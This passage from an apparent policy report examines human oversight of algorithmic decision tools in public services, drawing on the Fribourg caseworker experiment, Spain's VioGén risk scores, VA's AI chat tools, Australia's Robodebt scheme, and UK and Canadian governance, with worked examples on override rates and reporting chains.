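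Officials may also follow advice selectively. Gaudeul and colleagues cite several studies in which people's reliance on AI depends on whether it supports what they already believe, including Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's 2023 article on public officials' "selective adherence" to algorithmic advice. An official who suspects a group of claimants would accept a tool's warnings about that group and question its warnings about others. The Joint Research Centre's results support this only in part, because professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with AI as without it.

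Officials can also respond to a tool in ways that nobody intended. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses an experiment at the public employment service of the Swiss canton of Fribourg. An algorithm predicted how long each newly registered person would stay unemployed, so that caseworkers could give early help to those at risk of a long spell. Each caseworker saw the predictions for a random half of their clients. The analysis covers 86 caseworkers and 3,183 job seekers who registered between October 2013 and February 2014.

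The caseworkers gave extra attention to the wrong group, people who already had good prospects. When the algorithm predicted an unemployment spell of 90 days or less, caseworkers who saw the prediction were more likely to hold a second meeting within a month. These people then left unemployment even faster. Meetings did not increase in the same way for people with long predicted spells. Caseworkers did not show this pattern when they relied on their own expectations, so the predictions seem to have caused it.

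Arni and Körtner think caseworkers were responding to their supervisors, who monitor how long clients stay unemployed and discuss cases with staff. If a client who the algorithm predicted would find work in two months is still unemployed after six, the caseworker looks responsible. Extra meetings with such clients reduce the risk of blame. This explanation fits the data, but the experiment did not test it, because it didn't vary how supervisors behaved. If it is correct, training caseworkers to read predictions better would not solve the problem, because they were responding sensibly to how they were judged.

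The predictions were also poor, explaining less than 1 per cent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, against 3.3 per cent for the caseworkers' own estimates. Caseworkers rearranged their meetings without knowing how accurate the algorithm was.

### The errors that do most harm

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers a series of questions, VioGén assigns one of five risk levels, and that level determines how much protection the woman receives. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid, who went to the police in Madrid in 2022 after her husband beat her. An officer entered answers to 35 questions, and VioGén rated her risk as low. The police accepted that rating, Hemid went home, and her husband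 later killed her.

A woman may die if VioGén rates her risk too low, whereas a rating that is too high leads police to spend time protecting someone who didn't need it. The system's designers took particular care to keep underestimates rare, according to a book about its development, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*. But officers find it harder to learn from errors that are rare. Most women with low scores will not suffer another reported attack in the following weeks, so an officer who accepts every low score will nearly always seem to have been right.

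The timetable for reassessments adds to the difficulty. Police reassess a case within 72 hours if the risk is extreme, seven days if it is high, 30 days if it is medium and 60 days if it is low. A poster by Martinez, Garcia and colleagues gives an interval of up to 90 days where VioGén detects no risk. This is a reasonable way to ration police time if the scores are right, but a woman whose score is wrongly low waits longest for her next routine assessment, unless there is another incident or the police learn something new. *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (The Star, 2025), which draws on New York Times reporting, put the number of active cases at more than 100,000 in November 2024, with about 85 per cent of them rated as facing little risk.

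Reviewers will also miss errors that they share with the tool. In Fribourg, the algorithm underestimated how long people would stay unemployed by an average of 65 days, and the caseworkers underestimated it by 82. A caseworker who expects someone to find work even sooner than the algorithm predicts has no reason to lengthen the prediction.

Other serious errors lie in the design and never appear as an odd result in a single case. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) examined the statistics behind the Polish profiling tool and found that the tool's data on unemployed people were unreliable. It also found that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model, misconceived its central variable, and fitted the formula to prior assumptions instead of the results of their analyses. A counsellor could have interviewed people for years without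 discovering these errors, because every profile she saw came from the same formula.

### What an override rate measures

According to the best-known figure on human review in a deployed public system, Spanish police accept VioGén's result about 95 per cent of the time. Eticas, AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* and the book on the system's development all trace this figure to a single study from 2014. The Star attributes the same percentage to the New York Times. The agreement among these accounts is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks.

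The figure is also from 2014, so it can't establish how often officers override the present system. Police replaced the questionnaires in September 2016, and a new version of the system, VioGén-2, came into use in October 2024. According to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025), a new protocol adapting police procedure to VioGén-2 took effect on 1 July 2025.

Even a current rate would leave the main question open. Eticas infers from the 95 per cent that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and are handing their judgement over to the system. That may be true, but an excellent tool with careful reviewers would produce the same number. Suppose benefits staff review 1,000 recommendations to grant or refuse, and override 50 of them:

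| What happens | Tool's errors | Errors corrected | Correct recommendations overturned | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff find every error | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff override only when they are right, but miss most errors | 200 | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| Half of the overrides are right | 100 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Staff override at random | 100 | 5 | 45 | 140 |

The acceptance rate is 95 per cent in every row. If *E* is the number of errors the tool makes, *C* the number that staff correct and *H* the number of correct recommendations they overturn, the number of wrong decisions after review is *E* − *C* + *H*. Review therefore reduces the number of errors if *C* is larger than *H*, but the override rate gives only *C* + *H*, so it can't show which is larger.

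Procedures affect the rate as well. In VioGén, the officer supplies the answers that produce the score, so agreeing with it partly means agreeing with herself. At the end, she can accept the result or choose another level and give reasons, which takes more effort. According to the developers' book, officers' corrections are welcome because officers know the case best, but an automatic formula is also meant to reduce the subjectivity of tens of thousands of assessors. The procedure therefore relies on officers to catch the tool's mistakes using the same judgement that the tool limits.

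In Poland, a count of changed profiles would have understated how often counsellors disagreed with the profiles, because the rules discouraged changes. A counsellor who wanted a different result could also have chosen a different answer on the questionnaire, which would not have counted as an override.

A high override rate is not reassuring either. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment very often went against the AI's advice, but its discrimination still affected their choices. Green describes judges in several US jurisdictions who frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased the number in detention. In some studies, judges also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Some official guidance suggests that a decision should count as fully automated if staff agree with the algorithm too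 often. An office could satisfy such guidance by encouraging overrides without checking whether they were right.

To check whether review works, an office has to examine the recommendations staff accepted as well as those they rejected. It can have experienced staff decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the tool's output. It can also insert test cases with known errors and count how many reviewers find them. Spatola recommends testing people after repeated exposure to the tool, when they have had time to come to rely on it.

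### Green's objection and the replies to it

Green argues that weak review is worse than useless. Once a law requires a human reviewer, politicians and the public feel safer about an algorithm they might otherwise have rejected, which legitimises flawed tools. The requirement also shifts blame from the leaders who chose the tool to frontline staff, who have little power over it.

Green uses a 2016 Wisconsin case to show how this happens. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, provided that judges kept their discretion and received a written list of concerns about the tool. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that this reasoning is self-defeating, because there is no reason to use a score that may only support a sentence the judge would have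 reached anyway. To improve sentencing, the score has to influence some sentences, and then its errors matter.

The same reasoning applies to tools that need frequent correction. Green says that if officials trust an algorithm only with a large number of overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. If it leaves out a factor essential to the decision, they should add that factor or stop using the algorithm.

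His alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, has two stages. An agency that wants to use an algorithm must first justify this in writing, with evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that any proposed human review works. The public must then review and approve the justification before the agency may begin. This moves the central question from caseworkers to the people who decide whether to adopt the tool. However, both stages come before adoption, so the arrears fault in the benefits office might go unnoticed. If the test data contained few lump-sum payments, nobody would notice the fault until it affected real claimants.

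Some critics of human oversight draw a milder conclusion. The article in The Parliament Magazine notes that people have successfully taken over when their self-driving cars were getting into danger, and argues that regulators should require tests of oversight in each application. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, agrees and adds that nobody should rely on oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or increases it. This is close to Green's position, since he also asks agencies for evidence, but he would keep the tool out of use until the public had approved that evidence.

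Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, accepts that empirical studies consistently find no improvement in system performance from human oversight, but objects that they generalise from highly stylised experiments and treat oversight as a single thing. The law requires people in at least three positions: as the final decision-maker, as the operator of a system, and as one input in a supply chain. Each position gives the person different powers and a different relationship with the organisation. The objection is reasonable for public bodies, because an experiment in which strangers rate loan applicants for a few euros may not predict what a social worker does with a family she has known for two years.

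Removing a flawed tool brings back the errors that people made before, so an agency needs to measure those errors too before it can say which arrangement is better. Without AI, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment discriminated against men and Italians, and the Fribourg caseworkers were more over-optimistic than a very weak algorithm. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can predict some outcomes more accurately and fairly than officials do.

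Green's argument is stronger on the narrower claim that a human reviewer is not a sufficient safeguard, and none of the replies depends on denying that claim. The EDPS reached the same view in 2025, writing that just including a person is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes.

### When a team decides

Much of this research is about one person working alone with an AI tool. Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2022), in *High-stakes team based public sector decision making and AI oversight*, point out that hierarchical teams often make the most serious public decisions, such as those in child welfare. Their paper sets out research questions and doesn't test how such teams perform.

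A second reviewer can help a great deal if she works independently. In the benefits office, caseworkers catch 40 of the 80 faulty refusals each month. If team managers checked every refusal afresh and caught half of the remaining errors, only 20 would get through. But if the managers read a summary that repeats the tool's reasons, they may miss the same errors as the caseworkers, in which case 40 would still get through, though two people had signed each one. Adding the managers could let more than 40 through if each reviewer relies on the other to do the checking, as Gaube and colleagues warned.

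Teams can also divide a case so that everyone follows the procedure but nobody compares the tool's recommendation with the evidence. For example, one official might interview the claimant and see the payslip, another enter the data and a third sign the decision. The third official can override the recommendation but has never seen the payslip, and the first may not know what the tool recommended.

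VioGén works partly in this way. When a woman reports violence, an officer completes the first assessment, which the police send to the court and the prosecutor. Other police units, responsible for protecting her, carry out the later assessments with a different questionnaire. More people therefore have a chance to notice a mistake, but they may equally treat the score as already checked by a colleague. The 95 per cent figure counts agreement by the officer completing an assessment, so it can't show whether a judge or a protection unit later relied on the score or questioned it.

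### What only a higher level can see

Even careful reviewers can't catch some failures by checking individual cases, because the failures appear only across many cases. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a professional who chose a man over a woman could usually point to his income or his interview score. Researchers saw the bias when they compared nearly 17,000 choices. A caseworker who makes a hundred decisions a month could review each one honestly and find nothing wrong.

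Caseworkers also can't see what they would have done without the tool. In Fribourg, the employment service had withheld the predictions in half of the cases, so researchers could compare the two halves and discover the misplaced meetings. Caseworkers can't set up such a comparison for the whole service, but managers can introduce a new tool in some teams before others, or hide its output in a random share of cases where doing so is safe.

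When a tool selects cases, staff never see the ones it leaves out. An inspector who visits the restaurants that an algorithm recommends can discover that some of them are clean, but not that a dangerous kitchen two streets away was left off her list. Her managers could find out whether the algorithm misses such kitchens by sending inspectors to a few restaurants chosen at random, though some of those visits would have been more useful at restaurants the algorithm recommended.

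Caseworkers are unaware of the errors they let through for a simpler reason, because they would have corrected any they recognised. Pooling the reasons for overrides, as office B did, reveals faults that at least some staff have noticed. Finding the others requires rechecking accepted recommendations. In office A, 40 of the 840 monthly refusals are wrong. A random sample of 200 refusals would contain about nine or ten of them, and someone who decided those claims again from the original documents would soon notice the lump-sum wages. At forty minutes a claim, this would take about 133 hours, most of one person's working month. A caseworker has neither the time nor access to her colleagues' files, so a senior official has to order the check and pay for it.

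## How problems are reported upward

A senior official is unlikely to pay for such a check unless she has reason to suspect a fault, and that reason usually has to come from her staff or the public. Reports can reach her by several routes, which carry different information and fail in different ways. Even if her office has a good complaints procedure, she may know nothing about the errors that caseworkers correct every day.

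### Six routes upward

| Route | What it carries | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation of a case: a caseworker passes a claim she can't settle to someone with more authority | Full detail of one case, while the decision can still change | The senior person settles the claim and nobody asks whether others are like it |
| Override records: staff log each departure from the tool's recommendation, with a reason | Counts by type of claim for the whole office | The log contains only errors that staff noticed, and hurried staff may pick any reason |
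| Incident reports: someone fills in a form about harm or a near miss | An account of what went wrong and perhaps why | The person reporting doesn't realise that the tool played a part |
| Pooled complaints and appeals: an analyst sorts them by cause | Facts that only the claimant knew | Many people who suffer an error never complain |
| Sample checks: experienced staff decide some files again | An estimate of all errors, including those nobody noticed | A small sample can miss a rare fault, and the file may lack the evidence that would show it |
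| Protected disclosure: an official reports wrongdoing outside her chain of command, with legal protection against reprisals | Problems that her managers are hiding or refuse to hear about | Staff fear that colleagues will identify them anyway |

Escalation is the fastest way to help the claimant. A caseworker who can't make sense of a wage record asks her manager, who works out that it includes five months' arrears, and the claimant gets her money that week. But unless one of them records the reason, the supplier of the tool never hears about the problem. An override log with forty entries marked "arrears" shows a pattern but not what the tool misread, so each entry needs a case number that leads back to the payslip.

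Complaints and appeals can expose errors that every official missed, because claimants know what they earned. But someone has to read them together, which is difficult if each one goes to the caseworker responsible, as with Avola. Sample checks are the only one of these routes that works even if nobody has noticed and reported a problem.

### 180,000 reports and no mention of AI

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health service for military veterans, gives its staff two general-purpose AI chat tools that they may use with patient information. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that staff used them to draft clinical notes and summarise patients' care. Staff had shared 135 prompts (instructions for the tools) in an internal app, 79 of them clinical.

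VA's existing patient safety system receives about 180,000 reports a year of medical errors and near misses. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

The tools may still have made mistakes. The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical documents that found a 1.5 per cent rate of hallucinations, or false content presented as fact. The study classed 44 per cent of these hallucinations as major because they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

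The reporting form is a more likely explanation, because its list of causes did not include AI. VA's patient safety centre had asked for an AI category in 2025, but the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, had made no formal decision. The centre's AI lead told the inspectors that a safety manager might file an incident according to what happened to the patient and never identify the tool's role. For example, if a chat tool left an allergy out of a summary, the report might describe only a medication error. VA also had no way to tell which records staff had written with AI, so nobody could check them later.

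VA had been more careful with Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes. It classed that tool as high-impact, which triggers requirements for testing, monitoring and human oversight. It did not class the chat tools this way, although staff used most of the clinical prompts for a similar job. VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. One leader said the federal guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". However, individual clinicians are poorly placed to see a pattern across the whole service.

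In a preliminary memo in January 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General (2026) warned that the health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The patient safety centre then planned to add an AI category to the reporting system and to teach staff to recognise incidents in which AI played a part. The new category will still miss errors that nobody connects with AI. VA aims to complete its response by April 2027.

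### What pooled records reveal

In a larger hypothetical benefits office, 200 caseworkers each decide 50 claims a month, or 10,000 in all. The tool's recommendation is wrong in 6 per cent of the 1,000 claims from people with irregular incomes and in 0.5 per cent of the other 9,000. Caseworkers catch half of the errors in each group and never overturn a correct recommendation.

| | Irregular income | Other claims |
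|---|---|---|
| Claims a month, whole office | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Tool's errors | 60 | 45 |
| Errors that staff override | 30 | 22.5 |
| Overrides as a share of claims | 3% | 0.25% |
| Claims a month, one caseworker | 5 | 45 |
| Errors she overrides a month | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Average time between them | 6.7 months | 8.9 months |

The typical caseworker catches an irregular-income error every six or seven months and some other error about every nine months. The two kinds seem almost equally common to her, although the tool is twelve times as likely to be wrong about an irregular income. She would need years of careful notes to notice the difference.

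One month of pooled records is enough to show the problem. Staff overrode the tool in 3 per cent of irregular-income claims and 0.25 per cent of the rest. If the tool were equally reliable for both groups, about 5 of the month's 52 or 53 overrides would involve irregular incomes, instead of 30. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

To make this comparison, the office has to record the type of income and count all its claims as well as the overrides. An analyst who saw only the override counts, 30 in one group and 22 in the other, would have little reason for alarm. The comparison also assumes that staff are equally good at spotting both kinds of error. Suppose they caught only one in ten errors on irregular-income claims, because irregular pay is harder to check. The log would then show overrides in 0.6 per cent of those claims, and the tool would seem 2.4 times as unreliable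 on them rather than twelve times.

### When nobody overrides

If the caseworkers are so short of time that they accept every recommendation, all 105 errors go through each month and the override log is empty, just as it would be if the tool made no errors.

A manager can tell the difference by asking experienced staff to decide 200 files from each group again without seeing the tool's output. They should find about 12 errors in the irregular-income files and 1 in the others, though both numbers will vary by chance. The irregular-income sample would contain between 9 and 15 errors about seven times in ten, and the other would contain no errors more than a third of the time. Even so, the irregular-income sample would nearly always contain clearly more errors.

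How the manager picks the files greatly affects what she finds. If she drew 400 at random from the whole office, only about 40 would involve irregular incomes. Her staff would find about four errors, split fairly evenly between these files and the rest, and she might conclude that the tool was wrong about 1 per cent of the time and needed no attention. At forty minutes a file, the check would take 267 hours of staff time, the same as the divided sample. But she can divide the sample by income only if she already suspects that income matters, and a few complaints or escalated cases may lead her to suspect it.

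### Warnings lost on the way

Once somebody has found the pattern, the warning still has to reach a person who can restrict the tool. Suppose it goes from a caseworker to a team leader, then to an area manager, a director and finally the head of the office. That takes four steps. If each step passes on 70 per cent of warnings, the share that arrives is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24.

About 24 per cent of the warnings reach the head, even though each person along the way passes on more than two-thirds of those they receive.

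A direct channel to the head, such as a monthly report from an analyst, gets many more warnings through. Suppose it delivers half of all warnings, whether or not the chain passes them on. A warning is then lost only if both routes fail, which happens 0.76 × 0.5 = 38 per cent of the time, so 62 per cent arrive. The office could get a similar result, 66 per cent, by persuading people at all four steps to pass on 90 per cent of warnings, but it would have to change the habits of many managers instead of adding one report.

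The 62 per cent figure assumes that the two routes are independent, but staff who are afraid to tell their team leader something may be just as afraid to write to the head. In the worst case, every warning that gets through the chain would also have arrived directly, and the total falls to 50 per cent. The calculation also assumes that all warnings are equally likely to get through, although managers are probably more likely to hold back unwelcome ones. It counts a warning as delivered even if the head does not act on it.

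### How Robodebt worked

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much that last point matters. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to *Part A*, the Australian Public Service Commission's account of a later inquiry into officials' conduct. The scheme automatically applied a fixed rule and did not learn from data, but a royal commission reconstructed in unusual detail who had known about its errors.

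The Department of Human Services (the payments department) paid benefits and recovered overpayments, and the Department of Social Services (the policy department) was responsible for benefits policy and law. The law based entitlement on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's data often showed only what an employer had paid them over a whole year.

For years the payments department had used differences between the tax data and people's own declarations to choose about 20,000 files a year for review. According to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), an officer would check the file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Under Robodebt, people had to explain the difference online themselves. If they didn't reply, or only confirmed the annual total, the system spread the total evenly over the fortnights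 and treated the result as their income.

Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly declaring that she earned nothing. If her employer had given the whole year as her period of work, averaging would spread her A$13,000 in pay evenly across the year, at A$500 a fortnight. The system would treat her as having failed to declare A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and it could raise a debt against her.

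She could clear this up with payslips, but the scheme went back about five years and the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Officials also deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The government had planned 866,857 of these reviews, which were to provide most of the A$1.7 billion it expected to save from a wider package of welfare measures.

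### What ministers were told

Officials had good evidence against averaging before the scheme began. In 2014 the payments department compared debts based on averaging with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95 per cent differed. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released this figure in a summary of the royal commission's report. In the same year, lawyers in the policy department advised that debts based on averaging might not be lawful. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that an assistant director in the payments department also had reservations about putting forward a proposal that nobody had tested with legal, policy or outside experts.

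Ministers received part of this in a February 2015 briefing, which said that the scheme would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, agreed that the two departments should work on that change. By early March, officials had written a cabinet proposal stating that no new legislation was necessary. The proposal did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way the department assessed income would not change. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

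Two inquiries disagree about whether Morrison should have noticed. The royal commission concluded that he was not entitled to accept the second document without asking why the legal position had changed, and that by failing to ask, he allowed cabinet to be misled. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) rejected this. It pointed out that the proposal was one of 51 in a single submission, that the committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks, and that its members worked mainly from summaries by the finance department. Ministers had to trust their departments to get through the work.

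Either way, a warning that had reached one minister in February was missing from the document his colleagues considered in March. The anti-corruption commission traced this partly to Mark Withnell, a general manager in the payments department. It found that he had deliberately misled the policy department by saying the scheme would not use averaging.

### What staff and claimants reported

The payments department ran a pilot in 2015 with 2,600 people. About 60 per cent did not respond when officials tried to contact them, so the department could reasonably expect that most cases would be decided by averaging. Staff drafted a briefing on the pilot for the department's secretary, its most senior official, but an email in November recorded that it was "not progressing to the Secretary". The royal commission could not establish whether somebody had told her the results in person or staff were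 afraid to deliver bad news.

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, first raised her concerns through the ordinary chain in 2016, going to her supervisor and an internal help desk, and then to an assistant director and a director. In January 2017 the secretary, Kathryn Campbell, assured all staff by email that the department had not changed how it assessed income. Taylor replied to her directly, explaining that the secretary was being misled. The Canberra Times reports that senior officials then met Taylor and told her they were considering her suggestions. She retired that July, convinced that nothing would change. The royal commission found that Campbell had failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

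Senior managers could also struggle to get their concerns heard. Karen Harfield, the general manager for customer compliance, testified that in January 2017 she suggested declaring a major incident so that the department could re-examine the assumptions behind the scheme. By her account, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission quotes, the deputy secretary above her angrily dismissed the idea and made clear that she should do as she was told.

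The public could see the problem by then. The department had been sending 20,000 notices a week since September 2016, and newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts. The national body for welfare charities wrote to the minister that December to explain why averaging produced errors. By 27 January 2017, according to its own figures, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online system.

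Some people accused under the scheme of owing money died by suicide. The royal commission found that officials may have reviewed each of those cases, but that the deaths did not lead either department to examine the scheme as a whole.

Appeals did not stop the use of averaging either. In 2016 and 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside a number of debts that relied on averaging, and on 8 March 2017 it concluded in one case that the practice was unlawful. The payments department did not appeal against that decision. It followed the tribunal's orders in the cases that were appealed but kept using averaging in others. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore.

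### What the Ombudsman was told

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal bodies, began examining the scheme in January 2017. The policy department gave his office a new legal opinion, which supported averaging "as a last resort", and withheld the one from 2014. When the office pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely said that the payments department had since adjusted the process to deal with the lawyers' concerns.

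The Ombudsman's staff found the department's legal advice unconvincing, according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, but the office did not commission its own. In its April 2017 report, the office criticised many technical faults and concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then cited the report to defend the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary in the policy department, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It made this finding and the one about Withnell on the balance of probabilities, and referred neither person for prosecution.

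In August 2018, an outside law firm's draft opinion told the policy department that it could not lawfully work out entitlement by averaging income. The department did not have the draft finalised or act on it. The government backed down only after two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General advised, in September 2019, that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. SBS News reports that a public service taskforce found that Campbell, her successor and ten other officials had breached the code of conduct.

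### Missing information and ignored information

Much of the relevant information in this case existed, and some of it reached people with the power to stop the scheme. The right remedy depends on whether nobody collected the information, it was collected but never reached people who could act on it, or those people disregarded it.

| What happened | In Robodebt | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody collected it | The department did not properly evaluate the pilot or test the online screens with users before the full launch | Sample checks, pooled records, trials |
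| Somebody stopped or altered it | The pilot briefing did not reach the secretary; the cabinet proposal left out averaging; officials gave the Ombudsman a false explanation | A direct channel; attaching original documents instead of summaries |
| It arrived and the recipient did not act | Taylor's email to the secretary; the tribunal's decisions | A duty to reply with reasons; publication |

A better override log would have done little to prevent Robodebt, since officials already had the 95 per cent figure in 2014. The direct channel in the relay example would not have been enough either, because Taylor's email went straight to the secretary and the scheme still continued for more than two years.

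The categories overlap when people avoid finding something out. In January 2017 an acting secretary, Barry Jackson, kept hearing that the department had always used averaging, and he asked what legal authority it had to do so. The department's lawyers started working on an answer. The royal commission found that Campbell told staff to stop that work because she was concerned the Ombudsman might learn that the scheme was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated that allegation and concluded that she had not engaged in corrupt conduct. Whatever the reason, Jackson's question did not lead to the independent advice that could have ended the scheme.

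The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which deal with these failures. It asked for better ways for frontline staff to give feedback and a process for managers to review it and respond. It also recommended that Cabinet proposals include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation. If the policy department leaves legal advice in draft for three months, the Commission said, it should have it finalised or record why not. The Commission also wanted officials to tell the secretary about significant tribunal decisions and senior staff to spend some time in frontline jobs.

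The National Anti-Corruption Commission said that by February 2026 the government had implemented the recommendations on legal advice in cabinet proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman, and most of those on government lawyers. These measures make it harder for a senior official to say later that she never received a warning, but they can't force anyone to heed one. The royal commissioner doubted that procedures would be enough, and thought that preventing another Robodebt would depend on the will of the government of the day.

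### Whether override records become surveillance

Managers can also use records of overrides against staff. They could ask why one caseworker disagrees with the tool more than her colleagues do, or treat every override as lost time. Staff would then have a reason to accept bad recommendations, or to correct them without logging the correction.

We have little direct evidence on override logs, but related evidence suggests this fear is reasonable. In Fribourg, supervisors' monitoring seems to have changed which clients caseworkers met. Staff who worked on Robodebt still feared repercussions years later, and Riotact (2023), a Canberra news site, reports that many would give evidence to the royal commission only anonymously. Their union's national secretary told The Canberra Times that managers had ignored, silenced and in some cases threatened staff who raised concerns.

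VA may be about to create a similar problem, because its planned guidance on chat tools includes penalties for inappropriate use, while its patient safety centre wants staff to report errors involving AI. A clinician who had used a tool in a way the guidance forbids would have to admit it, and risk a penalty, to report what went wrong. The VA Office of Inspector General cites guidance from two health organisations that recommends voluntary, blinded reporting, which does not reveal who made the report.

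The invented office of 200 caseworkers suggests that managers would lose little by leaving names out of the pooled log. The average caseworker there overrides about three recommendations a year. In any month, about three-quarters of caseworkers with exactly average skill would record no overrides, so a ranking of staff by monthly totals would mostly reflect luck. The comparison between irregular and other incomes is the same with or without names.

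Complete anonymity would also have drawbacks. Some overrides are discriminatory, as some US judges' were, and without names nobody could trace such a pattern to a person. Claimants may also need to know who decided their case. The office could keep the caseworker's name in the claimant's file but leave it out of the pooled log. An analyst outside the line of management could then match the log to the files for stated reasons, such as suspected discrimination. This protects staff only partly, because in a team of ten the date and type of claim may be enough to identify someone.

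Staff also have to trust managers to keep to these limits. If overrides drop soon after managers start using the log in appraisals, the office should reassess a sample of cases in which caseworkers accepted the tool's recommendation to find out whether the tool has improved or caseworkers have stopped disagreeing with it.

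## How authority and responsibility are passed down

A warning that reaches a senior official helps only if she can get the people below her to work differently. In the earlier example, the head of office B ordered caseworkers not to use the AI tool when deciding claims with wage arrears, and the calculation was based on the order working at once. Orders often don't work that quickly in practice, because staff may need more than an instruction to carry them out.

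### Four things to pass down

A senior official can pass four things to the people below her:

- *A rule* tells staff what to do, as the order about arrears does.
- *A named owner* has to answer for how the tool performs.
- *The power to stop the system* lets someone suspend the tool, for one type of claim or altogether, without first asking permission.
- *The time and skill to use that power* allow her to look for faults and recognise them.

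In the invented benefits office, each of these achieves little without the others:

| What arrives | What is missing | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A rule | Time | Staff can apply the order only to arrears they recognise. They were already overriding those 40 cases a month, so the other 40 people still get wrongful refusals. |
| A named owner | Power | A team manager has to explain the refusals, but she can't restrict the tool or change the quota. |
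| The power to stop the tool | An owner | All four team managers may suspend it. Each sees about ten extra refusals a month, too few to notice, and expects the others to act if something is wrong. |
| Time and skill | Power | An analyst finds the fault, and the tool keeps running while her report waits for the head. |

Of these problems, the rule that caseworkers have no time to follow would take the most resources to fix. A proper check takes 25 minutes more than the quota allows, so checking all 880 recommended refusals would add 367 hours a month, or about nine hours for every caseworker. The head could hire two or three more people, let decisions slow down or accept less checking of other claims. She could also pay the supplier to send any claim with one unusually large wage straight to a person. That would take much less staff time, but nobody below her has authority over the supplier's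 contract.

A senior official can email a rule or a name to forty people in a minute. Passing down power means giving up some of her own control, and passing down time costs money. Public bodies therefore seem likely to pass down rules and names more readily than power and time, and evidence from British councils and the Pentagon suggests that they do.

### National policy in British councils

Ministers set much of the UK's policy on AI in public services, but local councils deliver most of those services. For *Fault Lines*, researchers interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and technical specialists between June and August 2025, with a focus on support for children with special educational needs and disabilities. They found interviewees through professional networks and then through those interviewees' contacts, so the study can describe problems in detail but not show how common they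 are.

Councils had plenty of national guidance. In 2024 the government told civil servants never to put sensitive or personal data into generative AI tools. It replaced that guidance with a framework the same year, and the framework with a playbook in 2025. Interviewees nevertheless described council staff secretly putting internal case notes into ChatGPT. One said well over a thousand users a month appeared in their council's traffic to the site. Another described an AI policy as "buried somewhere", long-winded and full of IT jargon.

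Staff also lacked skills. *Fault Lines* cites a 2025 government review which found that 2 per cent of local public sector staff had a background in digital, data or technology, compared with 6 per cent across the whole public sector. Interviewees said that there was no formal AI training and that people taught themselves or copied colleagues. Some also doubted whether school leaders were qualified to lead on AI.

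When cautious senior managers took a long time to provide a safe, approved tool, staff sometimes turned to unapproved ones. Managers are then also less likely to learn of mistakes, because someone who isn't supposed to be using ChatGPT is unlikely to report that it got a child's assessment wrong.

The interviewees' most serious complaint was what the researchers call a "liability mismatch": the people formally responsible for overseeing AI lack the authority or ability to act. Even a council's digital lead may be unable to get a tool changed. One interviewee said councils were "at the mercy of vendors to an extent", because suppliers did not necessarily respond to feedback promptly.

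The researchers recommend training for particular roles, simple rules about where staff may put different kinds of data, and clear examples of safe and unsafe use. These would help with the policy that nobody could find, but would do less about the shortage of time and expertise. One interviewee doubted that having a policy necessarily changes what people do, and another said that best practice was only for councils "with a certain amount of capacity".

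### Canada: approval rises with the stakes

Canada's federal government limits what senior officials can delegate. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in an administrative decision. In the 2023 version, the main duties fall on the assistant deputy minister who runs the programme, or someone else the head of the department names. That person must have the system tested for bias, monitor its results, train staff and tell clients how to challenge a decision.

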